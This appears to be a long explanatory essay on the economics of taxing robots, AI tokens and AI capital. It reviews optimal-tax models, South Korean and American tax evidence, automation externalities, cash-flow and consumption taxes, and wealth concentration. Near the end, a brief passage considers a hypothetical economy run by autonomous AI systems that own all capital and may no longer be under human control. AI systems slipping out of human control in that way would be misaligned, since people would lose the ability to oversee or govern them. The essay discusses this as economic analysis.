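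The model gives no rates or date, although Growiec and colleagues think the turning point could come soon. By their reasoning, a token tax introduced before then would have the wrong sign. In *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, Choi and Connell (2026) use a different model of automation. They consider any fixed policy "unacceptably fragile" because even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether AI will replace workers or complement them. Representative Casar's token tax would adjust over time, but in response to unemployment rather than the relative pay on which these models depend.

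### A long-run tax of zero

Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, compare a robot tax with other taxes. Their model of the American economy has skilled workers, unskilled workers and capitalists, who make up 1 per cent of the population and do all the saving. They assume that robots and AI become 50 per cent more productive, then change one tax at a time and give any extra revenue to unskilled workers. They compare the economy before these changes and after all investment has adjusted, but not during the transition.

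In this model, the best robot tax is zero. A low tax would benefit unskilled workers, but it would permanently reduce investment in robots, so everyone else would lose more than those workers gained. This result depends on counting a 1 per cent rise in consumption equally for a cleaner and a capitalist. A government that gave more weight to the worst-off would choose a positive rate.

In the revised version of July 2026, the best robot tax is 0.2 per cent if automation becomes 150 per cent more productive, and 1 per cent if it becomes 200 per cent more productive. The elasticity of substitution between robots and unskilled workers has a larger effect on the best tax. At the model's normal value of 1.9, a 1 per cent fall in the cost of robots relative to unskilled labour leads firms to use 1.9 per cent more robots per unskilled worker. At a value of 20, where the two are almost interchangeable,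 the best tax approaches 10 per cent.

The study's result for capital income tax also changed the least in revision. The best rate was zero in April and 3.6 per cent in July, with a negligible benefit. The best policy on consumption changed from a tax cut in April to a tax of 66.8 per cent of the pre-tax price in July. That consumption tax would reduce output by a fifth, and *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era* warns against reading it as a recommendation. The rate shows how much the model's measure of welfare improves when a broad tax pays for transfers to the workers whom machines replace.

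The weavers' other remedy was to cut taxes on low-paid workers, and the task model suggests a reason to consider it. *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) takes a task-based approach to optimal taxation. In such models, a firm compares the full cost of a worker, including tax, with the cost of a machine. A progressive labour tax, with low rates on low pay, can therefore keep people doing some tasks without a tax on machines.

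In *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, however, cutting the tax on unskilled wages from 18.4 to 14.3 per cent raises output by 1.4 per cent but leaves unskilled workers, whom the cut is meant to help, slightly worse off. Their loss probably comes from their transfers, which the tax cut reduces almost to nothing. The study attributes the loss to longer hours, but these workers choose their own hours, so working longer for higher take-home pay could not by itself harm them. A government that paid for the cut with some other tax, instead of lower transfers, might get a better result.

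### Why the answers differ

| Model | Can workers change occupation? | How the state supports workers | Period | Best tax on robots or AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Only before starting work | Common income tax | By decade from 2018 | 5.1%, 2.2%, 0.6%, then zero |
| Costinot and Werning | Left open | Common income tax | Single period | 1% to 3.7% |
| *Optimal Taxation of Robots* | Yes | Common income tax | Single period | At most 1% |
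| Growiec and colleagues | No | Support that depends on income | Every year | Subsidy first, tax later |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | No | Payments to unskilled workers only | Long run | Zero, or up to about 10% |

Workers' ability to move has the clearest effect. A robot tax helps people who cannot leave an occupation that is being automated, so it is most useful where there are many of them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles compare their model, in which new generations can learn a different trade, with one by Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici, in which workers keep the same skill level for ever. The reason for the tax is the same in both models, but in Slavík and Yazici's the best tax on equipment starts high and keeps rising.

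Nakatani and Miyamoto's optimal tax of zero depends a good deal on the payments available in their model. The state can identify unskilled workers and send money to them alone, so it has less need to raise their wages indirectly. That brings the model close to the conditions of the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem. Actual governments can pay people who have low incomes or have lost their jobs, but an engineer who chose to work half the week might qualify too.

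The optimal tax also depends on the time horizon. A model that looks only at the long run counts the full cost of having fewer robots but leaves out the decades in which older workers have no other work to move to, so the optimal tax on robots can be 5 per cent now and zero in the long run. However, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer (2024), in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, asked which policies workers would prefer and found that workers gain from lower taxes on capital during the transition. Allen's account of Britain, where wages stagnated until investment caught up with technology, suggests a reason. The results differ partly because a tax limited to robots discourages investment in the equipment that replaces routine workers, while a tax on all capital also discourages investment in the buildings and tools they use.

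For AI, the elasticity of substitution may be the most important number and the hardest to know in advance. The value of 1.9 comes from research on robots. An AI agent that could do a clerk's whole job would be a much closer substitute, which would point to a tax rate nearer 10 per cent than zero.

### Two routes to a temporary tax

The classical texts imply that a tax on machines protects wages only where machinery reduces the demand for labour. In the modern models, the case for a tax depends instead on whether machines widen pay gaps between workers. If robots raise the routine wage from £10 to £11 and the engineer's from £15 to £20, both groups gain, but a government following these models might still tax robots to share the gain more evenly. If AI instead cut every wage by a fifth, workers as a class would suffer, as Ricardo feared, but relative pay would not change. The models would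 then offer no reason for a robot tax based on wage gaps, and the case for taxing would rest on what the owners had gained.

The harm Ricardo described does not fit easily into these models because they assume that anyone who wants work at the going wage can find it. His dismissed workers have no wage because the fund that paid them has shrunk. An optimal tax model in which people search for jobs and sometimes fail to find them might favour a higher rate if the tax kept people in work, or a lower one if it discouraged firms from creating jobs.

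The two arguments agree more closely on timing, since both imply that the case for a tax fades. In the classical inference, it fades as new savings restore the fund for wages. In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model, it fades as workers who cannot change occupation retire. Either process can finish well before the other. By 1847, British wages in general had begun to rise, so Ricardo's reason for a tax on power looms would have been weakening. But tens of thousands of people were still weaving by hand, and many were too old to learn another trade. The modern argument would have justified keeping a small tax for their sake. If owners instead put all their new savings into more machines, the classical case could outlast the modern one.

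The modern argument for an end date also assumes that young people can train for work that machines will not take over, and can tell in advance which work that is. This was reasonable for industrial robots. But if AI keeps moving into new occupations, people who train for one that seems safe may be trapped in it ten years later, and new people will keep joining the group the tax is supposed to protect. The tax would then have no natural end until machines did nearly all the work. At that point it would lose its purpose, because it works by raising wages and cannot help people who no longer earn any.

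## Whether firms automate too much

A government that taxes robots to narrow pay gaps accepts a small loss of output in exchange. A separate argument for taxing machines is that firms adopt some that leave the country as a whole worse off. If so, a tax could make the country better off in total, and a government could support it without favouring workers over owners.

A firm replaces a worker when a machine costs less than the worker's pay. The country gains only if the machine uses up less than the worker could produce elsewhere. One condition can hold without the other when taxes distort the firm's comparison or some of the harm falls on people the firm has no reason to consider.

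### Taxes that favour machines

Suppose a worker would do a job for £100 and a machine would cost £110. If tax adds 30 per cent to the cost of labour and 5 per cent to the cost of the machine, the worker costs the employer £130 and the machine £115.50, so the employer buys the machine. The country then uses £110 of resources on a job the worker would have done for £100.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the effective US tax rate on labour was between 25.5 and 33.5 per cent. They estimated that the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to about 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of this decline came from more generous depreciation allowances, which let firms deduct the price of equipment from their taxable profit sooner.

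On this analysis, taxing labour and capital equally would not be enough, because the labour market is itself distorted. Bargaining, or extra pay to motivate staff, can keep wages above the level at which more people would willingly work. Employers then hire too few people, as if labour bore an additional tax. Acemoglu and his co-authors put the best rates at 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital. In their simulation, moving from the tax system of the 2010s to these rates reduces the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raises employment by 4.02 per cent. The welfare gain is much smaller, at 0.38 per cent of consumption, partly because the new workers give up free time they value.

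With those rates in place, the best automation tax is zero, in line with the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem. The tax is a second choice for a government that cannot correct the rates. If taxes on labour and capital stay as they were in the 2010s, the best automation tax is 10.15 per cent, so firms automate a task only when doing so cuts its cost by more than that, and employment rises by 1.14 per cent. The tax keeps firms from adopting machines that barely save money, which were also the ones that reduced wages in the earlier example with ten tasks.

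In the simulation, a government that cannot cut labour taxes does better still by combining a 12.9 per cent automation tax with a cut in the capital tax from 10 to 8.39 per cent. Employment then rises by 1.59 per cent. The combination works because using more capital in tasks that machines already do makes the remaining workers more productive, whereas moving another task to machines displaces people. The ideal tax would discourage only the second use of capital, but a tax office would have to know which tasks people could still do nearly as cheaply as a machine.

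The high rate on capital is the least secure of these results. It depends on savers responding to tax about as much as workers do, and on the government balancing its budget in every period. In models where the government can build up assets, the best long-run tax on capital is usually zero.

The 2017 reform moved American law away from equal treatment of labour and equipment by letting firms deduct the whole price of most equipment in the first year. From 2023 that share fell by 20 percentage points a year, which narrowed the gap, but in July 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act restored the full deduction permanently. It also let companies deduct the cost of domestic research, including software development, as soon as they incur it. Payroll tax rates did not change, so the gap between taxes on labour and equipment is probably about as wide as it was in 2018.

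### Workers who cannot borrow

Finding a new occupation takes time, and few banks will lend to an unemployed person against future wages. In *Inefficient Automation* (2025), the economists Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi argue that these two problems make automation inefficient.

Suppose a bookkeeper loses £30,000 of pay while she retrains for a year, and her new career brings her an extra £33,000 the year after. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, that £33,000 is worth about £31,400 now, so she would come out ahead if she could borrow. If she cannot, she has to live on almost nothing for the year. She might then give up £1.50 of next year's income for another £1 now, so the £33,000 would be worth only £22,000 to her, less than the pay she lost. Her employer has no reason to count this loss when it decides how fast to automate. It weighs its own costs and savings at 5 per cent, the rate at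 which it can borrow.

The problem is inefficiency, because a loan would benefit both sides. Savers would accept 5 per cent interest, and the bookkeeper would pay far more. If nobody offers the loan, slower automation can help, since fewer people lose their pay at once and the rest have time to save or retrain. The harm does not depend on competition, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) point out in *The AI Layoff Trap*, and could arise with a single employer. Mill's case for slowing change rested on the fund for wages, not on credit.

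A tax is again a second choice, because the state could provide the missing money directly. The unemployment benefit in Senator Kelly's bill would give the bookkeeper at least £11,250, and a loan repaid from her new salary could cover the rest. A tax on automation would be cruder, because it would also delay machines that replace people who have savings or can move straight to another job.

### Two firms that share their customers

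Displaced workers are also customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that when a firm dismisses people, it bears only part of the resulting loss of sales, and its competitors bear the rest.

Two firms each employ 100 workers at £30,000 a year, and each worker makes one unit of output. Outside customers spend £5 million a year on the firms' goods, and the workers spend half their pay, or £3 million, on them. The firms share this £8 million equally, and each makes £1 million after paying wages. AI then becomes able to do a worker's job for £10,000, a saving of £20,000. Each job is harder to automate than the last, so the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from nothing for the first job to £20,000 for the hundredth.

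A dismissed worker recovers a fifth of her pay from another job or from benefits. Her income falls by £24,000, so she spends £12,000 less on the two firms' goods, and her former employer loses half of that. The firm replaces workers up to the 70th, whose replacement saves £20,000 but costs £14,000 in fitting and £6,000 in lost sales. If the two firms decided together, they would count the whole £12,000 in lost sales and stop at the 40th worker.

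| Workers replaced by firm A and firm B | A's profit, £ thousand | After a 20% profit tax | After a charge of £6,000 per automated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, none | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 40, 40 | 1,160 | 928 | 920 |
| 70, 40 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 830 |
| 40, 70 | 980 | 784 | 740 |
| 70, 70 | 1,070 | 856 | 650 |

Firm A makes £90,000 more by replacing 70 workers than by replacing 40, whatever firm B does. The same is true for B, so both replace 70 and make £1.07 million each, although each would have made £1.16 million if both had replaced 40. Foreseeing this doesn't change either firm's choice, because a firm that replaces 40 while the other replaces 70 makes only £980,000.

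A 20 per cent profit tax shrinks A's £90,000 advantage to £72,000. The tax reduces both the firm's gain and its loss from each replacement by a fifth, so the two still balance at the 70th worker. A charge of £6,000 per automated task raises the cost of each replacement, so the firm stops at the 40th worker, where £8,000 for fitting, £6,000 in lost sales and the £6,000 charge together equal the saving.

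In general, let *s* be the saving on each task, *d* the sales that all the firms together lose, *n* the number of firms, *t* the charge per task and *k* the cost of fitting AI into the last task. The share of tasks that each firm automates is

*a* = (*s* − *d*/*n* − *t*) / *k*,

as long as the result lies between 0 and 1. The rate of profit tax does not appear in the formula. With ten firms instead of two and no charge, each would automate 94 per cent of its tasks, because it would bear only a tenth of the lost sales. A monopolist would stop at 40 per cent.

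The profit tax has no effect on automation in the model because firms can deduct every cost of AI from their taxable profit. A real tax that disallowed or delayed some of those deductions would discourage some automation. Public ownership also does little. If workers received half of all profits, each firm would still replace about 66 people. A universal basic income would not change how much firms automate, since people would receive and spend it however many workers the firms dismissed.

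### Whether the lost sales are a loss to society

Sismondi had worried about the same loss of customers. The new model does not need Malthus's limit on people's wants, and it explains, as Sismondi did not, why employers who foresee the loss would still automate.

Say's reply to Sismondi, that somebody must be receiving the money, is still a serious objection. In the example, neither the firms' owners nor their AI suppliers spend any of their earnings on the two firms' goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that the problem shrinks but doesn't disappear if owners spend some of their profits on these goods. At 60 per cent, each firm would replace 57 workers, still more than 40. But owners could also spend the money in other industries, whose sales would then rise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas instead expect layoffs in other industries to make the loss of demand worse. Which happens depends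 on whether the people who gain from AI spend or invest their gains. Heavy investment in data centres is spending, even if it employs few of the people who lost their jobs.

A bigger difficulty is that the model includes the owners' loss from lower prices but not the customers' gain. The two firms make 200 units a year whether people or machines do the work, and the price falls until they sell them all. It falls from £40,000 to £31,600 when both firms replace 70 workers. Outside customers, who used to get 125 units for their £5 million, now get 158. The model's benchmark is the amount of automation that maximises the firms' joint profit, which is also what a cartel would choose. Competition normally reduces profits below that level, and economists do not usually regard this as waste.

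The example does contain real waste, but for another reason. Replacing the 70th worker uses £10,000 of computing and £14,000 of fitting to do work that she could have done. If she moves to a job where she produces more than £24,000, the country gains. If the best job she can find produces only £6,000, the country loses £18,000, less the value to her of any extra free time. The firm ignores this loss because it compares the £24,000 with her £30,000 wage. Acemoglu and colleagues build the same gap between a worker's wage and the value of her time elsewhere into their estimates, and it would exist even if a single firm served the whole market. The case for a charge on automation is therefore stronger when it rests on how badly displaced workers fare than when it rests on firms' lost sales.

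Wicksell would have answered that lower wages close this gap. In the model, lower wages do discourage automation, but they stop it completely only when they are close to the £10,000 cost of AI. Sismondi's remedy, making employers support the workers they dismiss, would go too far in the example. Covering a worker's full loss would cost £24,000 a year, more than the £20,000 saving from automation, so neither firm would automate.

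Falling profits alongside mass layoffs would be the best evidence for the theory, because cheaper production should normally raise profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for such a test. Even if it were, rising profits would not refute the theory. Both firms in the example earn 7 per cent more than they did before AI, but less than they could have.

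### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korean firms that invested in automated equipment could subtract part of its price from their tax bill. Until 2017 this credit was 7 per cent for small firms, 5 per cent for medium-sized firms and 3 per cent for large ones. In 2018 the government cut the rate to 3 per cent for medium-sized firms and 1 per cent for large ones, and left the rate for small firms unchanged. A medium-sized firm that spent $100,000 on robots now saved $3,000 in tax instead of $5,000. The change raised the net cost of a robot by about 2 per cent, so it is a fair test of the low robot taxes that most optimal tax models recommend.

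The reform is also useful to researchers because it applied to larger companies in general, whatever they were doing with robots. A new government reduced their tax breaks after taking office following the president's impeachment in 2017. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) includes a study, written with four co-authors, that uses the reform to make three comparisons. Industries with more affected firms cut their robot installations more than other industries did. Annual robot installations in Korean industries fell by about 30 per cent relative to the same industries in Japan after the reform. Affected firms also reduced investment by about 3 per cent of their total assets, compared with similar firms that kept the full credit.

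The effect on jobs is less clear. Across all affected firms, employment rose by 2 per cent, too little to distinguish from chance. Larger and older firms, which can usually raise money easily, took on about 4 per cent more workers. Their wage bills hardly changed, so the new employees were probably low-paid. Firms with less access to finance cut investment by about 5 per cent of their assets and hired no extra workers. An earlier version, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reported that affected firms in general increased employment, but the later figures do not support this.

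Kang, Lee and Quach studied the same reform in *The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (2024). According to Braun, they found that employment rose by about 3.8 per cent in firms with revenue between 50 and 200 billion won, while earnings per worker fell. Faivre and Cen read the results as a sign that a robot tax could be a cost-effective way to create jobs.

Sales and profits rose at the firms that hired more people. This is the most direct evidence that firms can automate too much, since it suggests that the old credit had led them to buy unprofitable robots. It is evidence against subsidising robots, but not necessarily for taxing them, because robots were still subsidised after the reform. Small firms kept their 7 per cent credit, and large firms kept 1 per cent.

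The size of these effects is uncertain. A 30 per cent fall in robot installations is a very large response to a 2 per cent rise in cost, so something else may have contributed. Firms may have expected the new government to go further, and the government also cut research credits for large companies and a credit for safety equipment. The firm-level data cover all fixed assets without separating out robots. If affected firms hired workers away from small ones, the comparison would count those moves as new jobs. South Korea also had about 1,000 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2021, by far the most in the world, and an additional robot may be worth less there than elsewhere.

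Koreans disagree about whether the robot tax is a success. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) rejected taxes on robots and tokens. It called for a 10 per cent investment credit for firms of every size, with the state spending some of the resulting revenue on retraining.

### American depreciation allowances

Accelerated depreciation in the United States made equipment cheaper, so it is a test in the opposite direction. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) compared counties whose industries stood to gain a lot from it with those whose industries stood to gain little. As Acemoglu and colleagues report, investment rose by 3.3 per cent more in the first group and employment by 2 per cent more, while wages did not change. If all equipment replaced workers, employment should have fallen.

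The Korean and American results are compatible if the type of equipment matters. The Korean credit was for automation, such as robots and computer-controlled machine tools. American firms could use the allowance for almost any equipment, including trucks and tools that need someone to operate them. A factory that expands in one county may also take jobs from another, so the comparison between counties shows where employment grew but is poor evidence of how much it grew nationally.

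In simulations by Acemoglu and colleagues, lower labour taxes, or lower capital taxes combined with an automation tax, would have raised employment much more than the general cuts in capital taxes between 2000 and 2018 did. Like a token tax, a depreciation rule for AI treats chips that replace staff the same as chips that help them. Removing special subsidies for automation and reducing taxes on low-paid work avoid this problem, since neither requires the state to decide which uses of AI replace people.

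## Taxing the normal return on AI capital and taxing its rents

A government might tax AI capital because a growing part of national income may go to its owners. Whether such a tax discourages investment depends on how much of that income is normal return rather than economic rent.

### Two taxes on one investment

Suppose a cloud company spends £100 on chips and receives £112 a year later, when the chips are worthless. Its investors require a 5 per cent return, so £5 of the £12 profit is normal return and £7 is rent.

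A 50 per cent income tax takes £6 of the profit and leaves the investors £106. They require only £105, so they still buy the chips. A weaker project that returns £105 is just worth doing without the tax. With the tax, the investors would keep only £102.50, so they put their money elsewhere. A project now has to return at least £110, so the tax stops projects that would return between £105 and £110.

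Under a cash-flow tax, the state shares both the outlay and the receipts, as a business partner would. At a rate of 50 per cent, the company deducts the whole £100 outlay from its other taxable income at once, which saves it £50. A year later it pays the state half of everything it receives.

| | Project returning £112 | Project returning £105 |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | £100 becomes £112 | £100 becomes £105 |
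| 50% income tax | £100 becomes £106 | £100 becomes £102.50 |
| 50% cash-flow tax | £50 becomes £56 | £50 becomes £52.50 |

Under the cash-flow tax, the weaker project still earns its investors exactly 5 per cent, so it goes ahead. The state gives up £50 on each project and needs £52.50 back to earn 5 per cent itself. It gets exactly that from the weaker project and £3.50 more, half the rent, from the better one.

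The income tax raises £6 on the better project, and a cash-flow tax would need a rate of about 86 per cent to raise the same amount. Either tax would leave the investors £1 more than they require, but only the income tax would stop the weaker project. However, the cash-flow tax would have the state pay about 86p of every pound the company spent, so owners would have a strong reason to pass off private spending as a business cost.

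*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) says that a cash-flow tax isolates rents only if firms can deduct their whole outlay immediately and cannot also deduct interest. Suppose the tax rate is 50 per cent and investors put £100 into a project. Deducting the outlay saves them £50, and they borrow the other £50 at 5 per cent. If they can also deduct the £2.50 of interest, they save another £1.25 and break even on a project that returns only £102.50, although the same £100 could earn £105 elsewhere.

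American firms can deduct interest, within limits, on top of their immediate deduction for equipment. The tax on the normal return from a data centre built with borrowed money may therefore be negative. Senator Warner's bill would deal with this by ending the immediate deduction for data-centre equipment, which would discourage some investment that earns only the normal return. Ending the interest deduction instead would bring the tax closer to a tax on rents alone.

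The tax also has to treat losses like gains. Suppose two start-ups each spend £100 on training a model. One receives £210 and the other nothing, so together they earn a normal return of 5 per cent and no rent. If the state covers half of both outlays and takes half of whatever they receive, their investors put in £100 and get £105. If it only takes half of the winner's £110 profit, the investors are left with £155 from an outlay of £200. They would have funded neither start-up if they had foreseen this. Korinek and Lockwood admit that treating gains and losses equally is hard in practice, since it means paying companies that fail.

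### The case for a zero tax on normal returns

A tax on returns takes a larger share of people's savings the longer they save. If someone invests £100 at 5 per cent, a 50 per cent tax on the return reduces what she has after one year by about 2 per cent. After thirty years she has £210 instead of £432, or 51 per cent less. The tax therefore works like a tax on spending whose rate rises the longer the spending is delayed.

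In the mid-1980s, the economists Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley each modeled people who plan for an endless future and concluded that the best tax on capital eventually falls to zero. In Judd's model this was true even for a government that cared only about workers who own no capital.

A calculation shows why workers might agree. Suppose savers insist on 5 per cent after tax. A 50 per cent tax then shrinks the capital stock until capital earns 10 per cent before tax. If output starts at 100, a third of it goes to capital, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is one, output eventually falls to about 71 and wages fall from 67 to 47. The tax raises 12, so workers are worse off even if they receive all of it.

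The classical prediction is that workers bear part of a tax on profits, and Ricardo thought that part would be small. In the calculation, workers lose more than the whole tax. However, the calculation compares the economy before the tax with the economy after all the capital has adjusted. During the adjustment, workers receive the revenue while wages have not yet fallen far.

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, showed that a zero tax does not follow from Judd's and Chamley's models. The result depends on how readily people postpone spending when saving earns a higher return. If they are reluctant to postpone it, owners who expect higher taxes later will save more now to protect their future income. The extra capital raises wages and tax revenue for a long time. The best tax in Judd's model then keeps rising, and if the government has no spending to finance,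 the tax eventually takes all wealth. If people postpone spending readily, the best tax does fall to zero, but a wealth tax may take centuries to drop below 1 per cent.

These results refute the claim that theory requires a zero tax, but they don't make a good case for a very high one. The rising tax works only if owners believe a government's announcements about taxes generations ahead. In *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, Sanchirico (2020) argues that both extremes come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity that matters little for actual policy.

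Diamond and Saez also consider the zero-tax results irrelevant to policy and recommend taxing capital income. Diamond himself proved, with Mirrlees, the theorem that rules out taxes on machines, so one can accept that theorem and still support taxing capital income.

The practical reasons for taxing capital income are easier to judge than the theorems. Company founders can often choose whether to take their income as salary or as profit. If salary is taxed at 45 per cent and profit is untaxed, a founder saves £45,000 by taking £100,000 as profit instead of salary. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) mentions this problem and adds that some investors earn higher returns than others, and that a tax on wages cannot reach those returns. It cites a model in which the best tax rate on capital income is 60 per cent if capital makes skilled workers more productive relative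 to others, and 48 per cent if it does not.

The best tax rate also depends on whether the capital already exists. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, points out that in theory the rate should be zero before anyone has decided to save and 100 per cent afterwards, because a tax cannot change past decisions. Actual governments are always somewhere in between. They have little time to tax the AI capital that owners have already built, because it loses value quickly. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell, cites an estimate that AI chips depreciate by 30 per cent a year. At that rate, today's chips would keep only a sixth of their value after five years, and a tax on chips would by then fall almost entirely on those that companies had bought knowing about the tax.

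### When wages can no longer fund the state

Korinek and Lockwood start from the present advice to leave the normal return alone, then ask how it changes as AI takes over work. Their first concern is that taxes on labour would fail. If *l* is labour's share of output and *h* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay, the most that a labour tax can raise, as a share of output, is

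*R* = *l* / (1 + *hl*).

With *h* at 0.5, taxes on labour could raise at most 46 per cent of output if labour's share were 60 per cent, 26 per cent if it were 30 per cent, and less than 10 per cent if it were 10 per cent. American governments collect about 25 per cent of output in tax. They could not raise that from labour alone if its share fell below about 29 per cent, and at 29 per cent the tax rate would have to be nearly 88 per cent. These limits are shares of output, so if AI made output much larger, revenue from wages might still grow.

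They recommend a tax on consumption instead. If the tax adds 25 per cent to shop prices, someone with £100 can buy goods worth £80 now. If she invests the money at 5 per cent, she can buy goods worth £84 next year, so her reward for waiting is still 5 per cent. If she finds the project that returns £112, the state collects £1.40 more when she spends the money, which is a fifth of the £7 rent. A steady consumption tax therefore taxes rents but not the normal return, much as a cash-flow tax does. It also falls on wages and on wealth that people already have, so a sudden increase is hard on pensioners living off their savings.

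Consumption is a smaller base than income, so a tax on it needs a higher rate to raise the same revenue. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all present American revenue would take a flat tax of about 31 per cent on personal income or 37.5 per cent on consumption. At high rates, people evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. If a government cannot set the consumption tax high enough, a modest tax on the normal return to capital becomes worthwhile, because it discourages little investment while it is small.

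Taxes on tokens and robot services fit this plan only if they fall on final use. If a family pays £50 for a robot to clean its house, the tax would apply to the £50, but not to the cleaning company's robots or the tokens it uses to plan their routes. Representative Casar's bill would instead tax what an AI company receives from both businesses and families. In a country whose value-added tax already covers AI services, a separate token tax on consumers would be useful only if there were a reason to tax those services more than others. Such a tax would change more in the United States, which has no value-added tax.

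Korinek and Lockwood then consider an economy run by autonomous AI systems that own all the capital and use part of the output for their own purposes. Taxes on wages and human consumption would raise little, so the state would have to tax the capital itself. In their simple case, the best yearly tax rate on capital equals the human discount rate, which measures how much more people value having something now than a year later and is commonly put at about 4 per cent.

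Suppose the AI systems' capital grows from £1,000 billion to £1,200 billion in a year, after they have met their own needs. A 4 per cent tax on the £1,200 billion gives people £48 billion, and the capital still grows by 15.2 per cent. A 10 per cent tax gives them £120 billion but cuts growth to 8 per cent. After about fourteen years, the lower tax would pay people more each year than the higher one.

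The 4 per cent tax applies to the whole stock, so it takes £48 billion, or 24 per cent, of the year's £200 billion gain. The best rate also depends on how people value later consumption. If they are less willing to wait for it, fast growth is a reason to take more of the stock now. In a variant that Korinek and Lockwood give, the best tax is about 11 per cent of the stock, which would be almost two-thirds of the gain.

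Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, asks why AI systems that humans no longer control would let humans tax them. The model does not address this, because it assumes that the government can still collect the tax. If humans remain in control, Weinzierl sees less need for caution about taxing capital. He argues that taxes on capital are already common because they help people accept the economic system as legitimate, and that discouraging some investment would be a minor loss in a world of abundance.

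### Taxing ownership or spending

Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel want to tax capital itself. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth tends to concentrate without limit. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because returns fell and wages rose as owners accumulated capital. They expect this correction to fail once machines can do all the work.

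Suppose one family has £100 million and another £1 million, and both earn 10 per cent a year. The rich family saves 80 per cent of its income and the other family 40 per cent, so their fortunes grow by 8 and 4 per cent a year. After fifty years, the rich family is 660 times as rich as the other, up from 100 times at the start. A flat tax on consumption would not slow the widening of this gap. A 50 per cent tax on the returns of large fortunes alone would cut the rich family's growth to 4 per cent, and the gap would stop widening.

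Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would discourage saving, which in a fully automated economy lowers the rate of growth and not just the level of output. They also accept that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally, would not discourage saving. They still prefer to tax capital, partly because ownership brings power as well as income, and partly because they fear that the rich would put off spending until a government lowered the consumption tax. Their disagreement with Korinek and Lockwood is therefore mostly about aims, since a consumption tax can pay for equal incomes but does not change who owns the machines.

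Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, complains that the debate about the essay keeps conflating separate questions, including who actually pays a tax. In the earlier calculation, workers paid because less capital meant lower wages. Under full automation, production would no longer need labour, so owners could not shift the tax to workers through lower wages. The tax would instead hurt everyone else by slowing growth in the income that paid for their transfers, so prediction 3 would still hold, but for a different reason.

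Ricardo disliked inheritance taxes because heirs do not save to make up for what the state has taken. Trammell and Patel like them because parents hardly save less when they expect the tax, since about half of what people leave is money they did not live long enough to spend. These points can both be true, because Ricardo's is about heirs and Trammell and Patel's is about parents. Ricardo's objection mostly no longer applies if the state invests the revenue instead of spending it.

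Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, survey most of the proposals and judge them by how much they would reduce inequality. In their framework, production needs hardware, such as chips and robots, and instructions from people or AI software. Once AI can do every essential task, software becomes abundant and the supply of hardware limits growth. Hardware's share of income then rises towards 100 per cent, and the shares of labour and software fall towards zero.

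They conclude that only policies aimed at the income or ownership of hardware will keep reducing inequality. They favour either equal payments to everyone, financed by taxes on capital, or universal basic capital, which gives everyone a share of capital they cannot sell. They consider a token tax the least effective policy in the long run, because it falls on the part of the economy whose income is vanishing.

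That judgement is too harsh on the token taxes now before legislators. In the survey's framework, a token tax falls only on what software earns, but the price of real tokens also covers chips and electricity. If £7 of a £10 token bill pays for hardware and power, a tax on the full bill would still raise revenue when software earns nothing. The survey also leaves out how much investment each policy would discourage, which is Korinek and Lockwood's main concern. It therefore supports taxing hardware to reduce inequality but does not show that the reduction would be worth the lost investment.

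Whether the public captures the rents also depends on how it gets its shares. Suppose a company has £100 of capital and earns £12 a year for ever after upkeep. If investors require a 5 per cent return, they will value it at £240. A public fund that buys the company pays £240 and earns only the normal return, because the price already includes the rents. A fund that receives the shares free, as in Senator Sanders's bill, gets both the £100 of capital and the £140 that the rents are worth. Buying shares is still useful as insurance, as Korinek and Lockwood stress. If AI turns out to be more profitable than investors expect, the fund gains just when revenue from taxes on wages is falling.

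### Where AI's rents lie and how long they last

Land is the clearest case. Nobody can make more of it or take it abroad, so a tax on its rent passes Ricardo's test. But Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at only about 5 per cent, excluding the extra value of urban land. Even a tax that took all of it would raise far less than the 25 per cent of output that American governments collect. The share might rise a great deal if robots and solar panels ever covered the planet, but it could stay low for a long time before that.

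A site's power connection resembles land for only a few years, because companies can build more power stations and lines. If the state took all the extra earnings from scarce connections, companies would have less reason to build them. Korinek and Lockwood give a similar warning about rare earths, metals used in computing hardware. The known deposits are fixed, but exploration finds more. They also list radio spectrum, satellite orbits and some unique datasets as resources that may earn rent.

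Chip designers may earn rents that chip buyers do not. Suppose a chip costs £5,000 to make, including a normal return on the factory, and its designer sells it for £20,000 because no rival's chip is as good. A tax on the £15,000 margin gives the designer no reason to change the price, since the price that earns the most before tax also earns the most after it. A compute tax on every chip would also affect designers who earn no margin of this kind. But some of the £15,000 is a return on years of research, and a designer who had expected it to be taxed away might have done less research.

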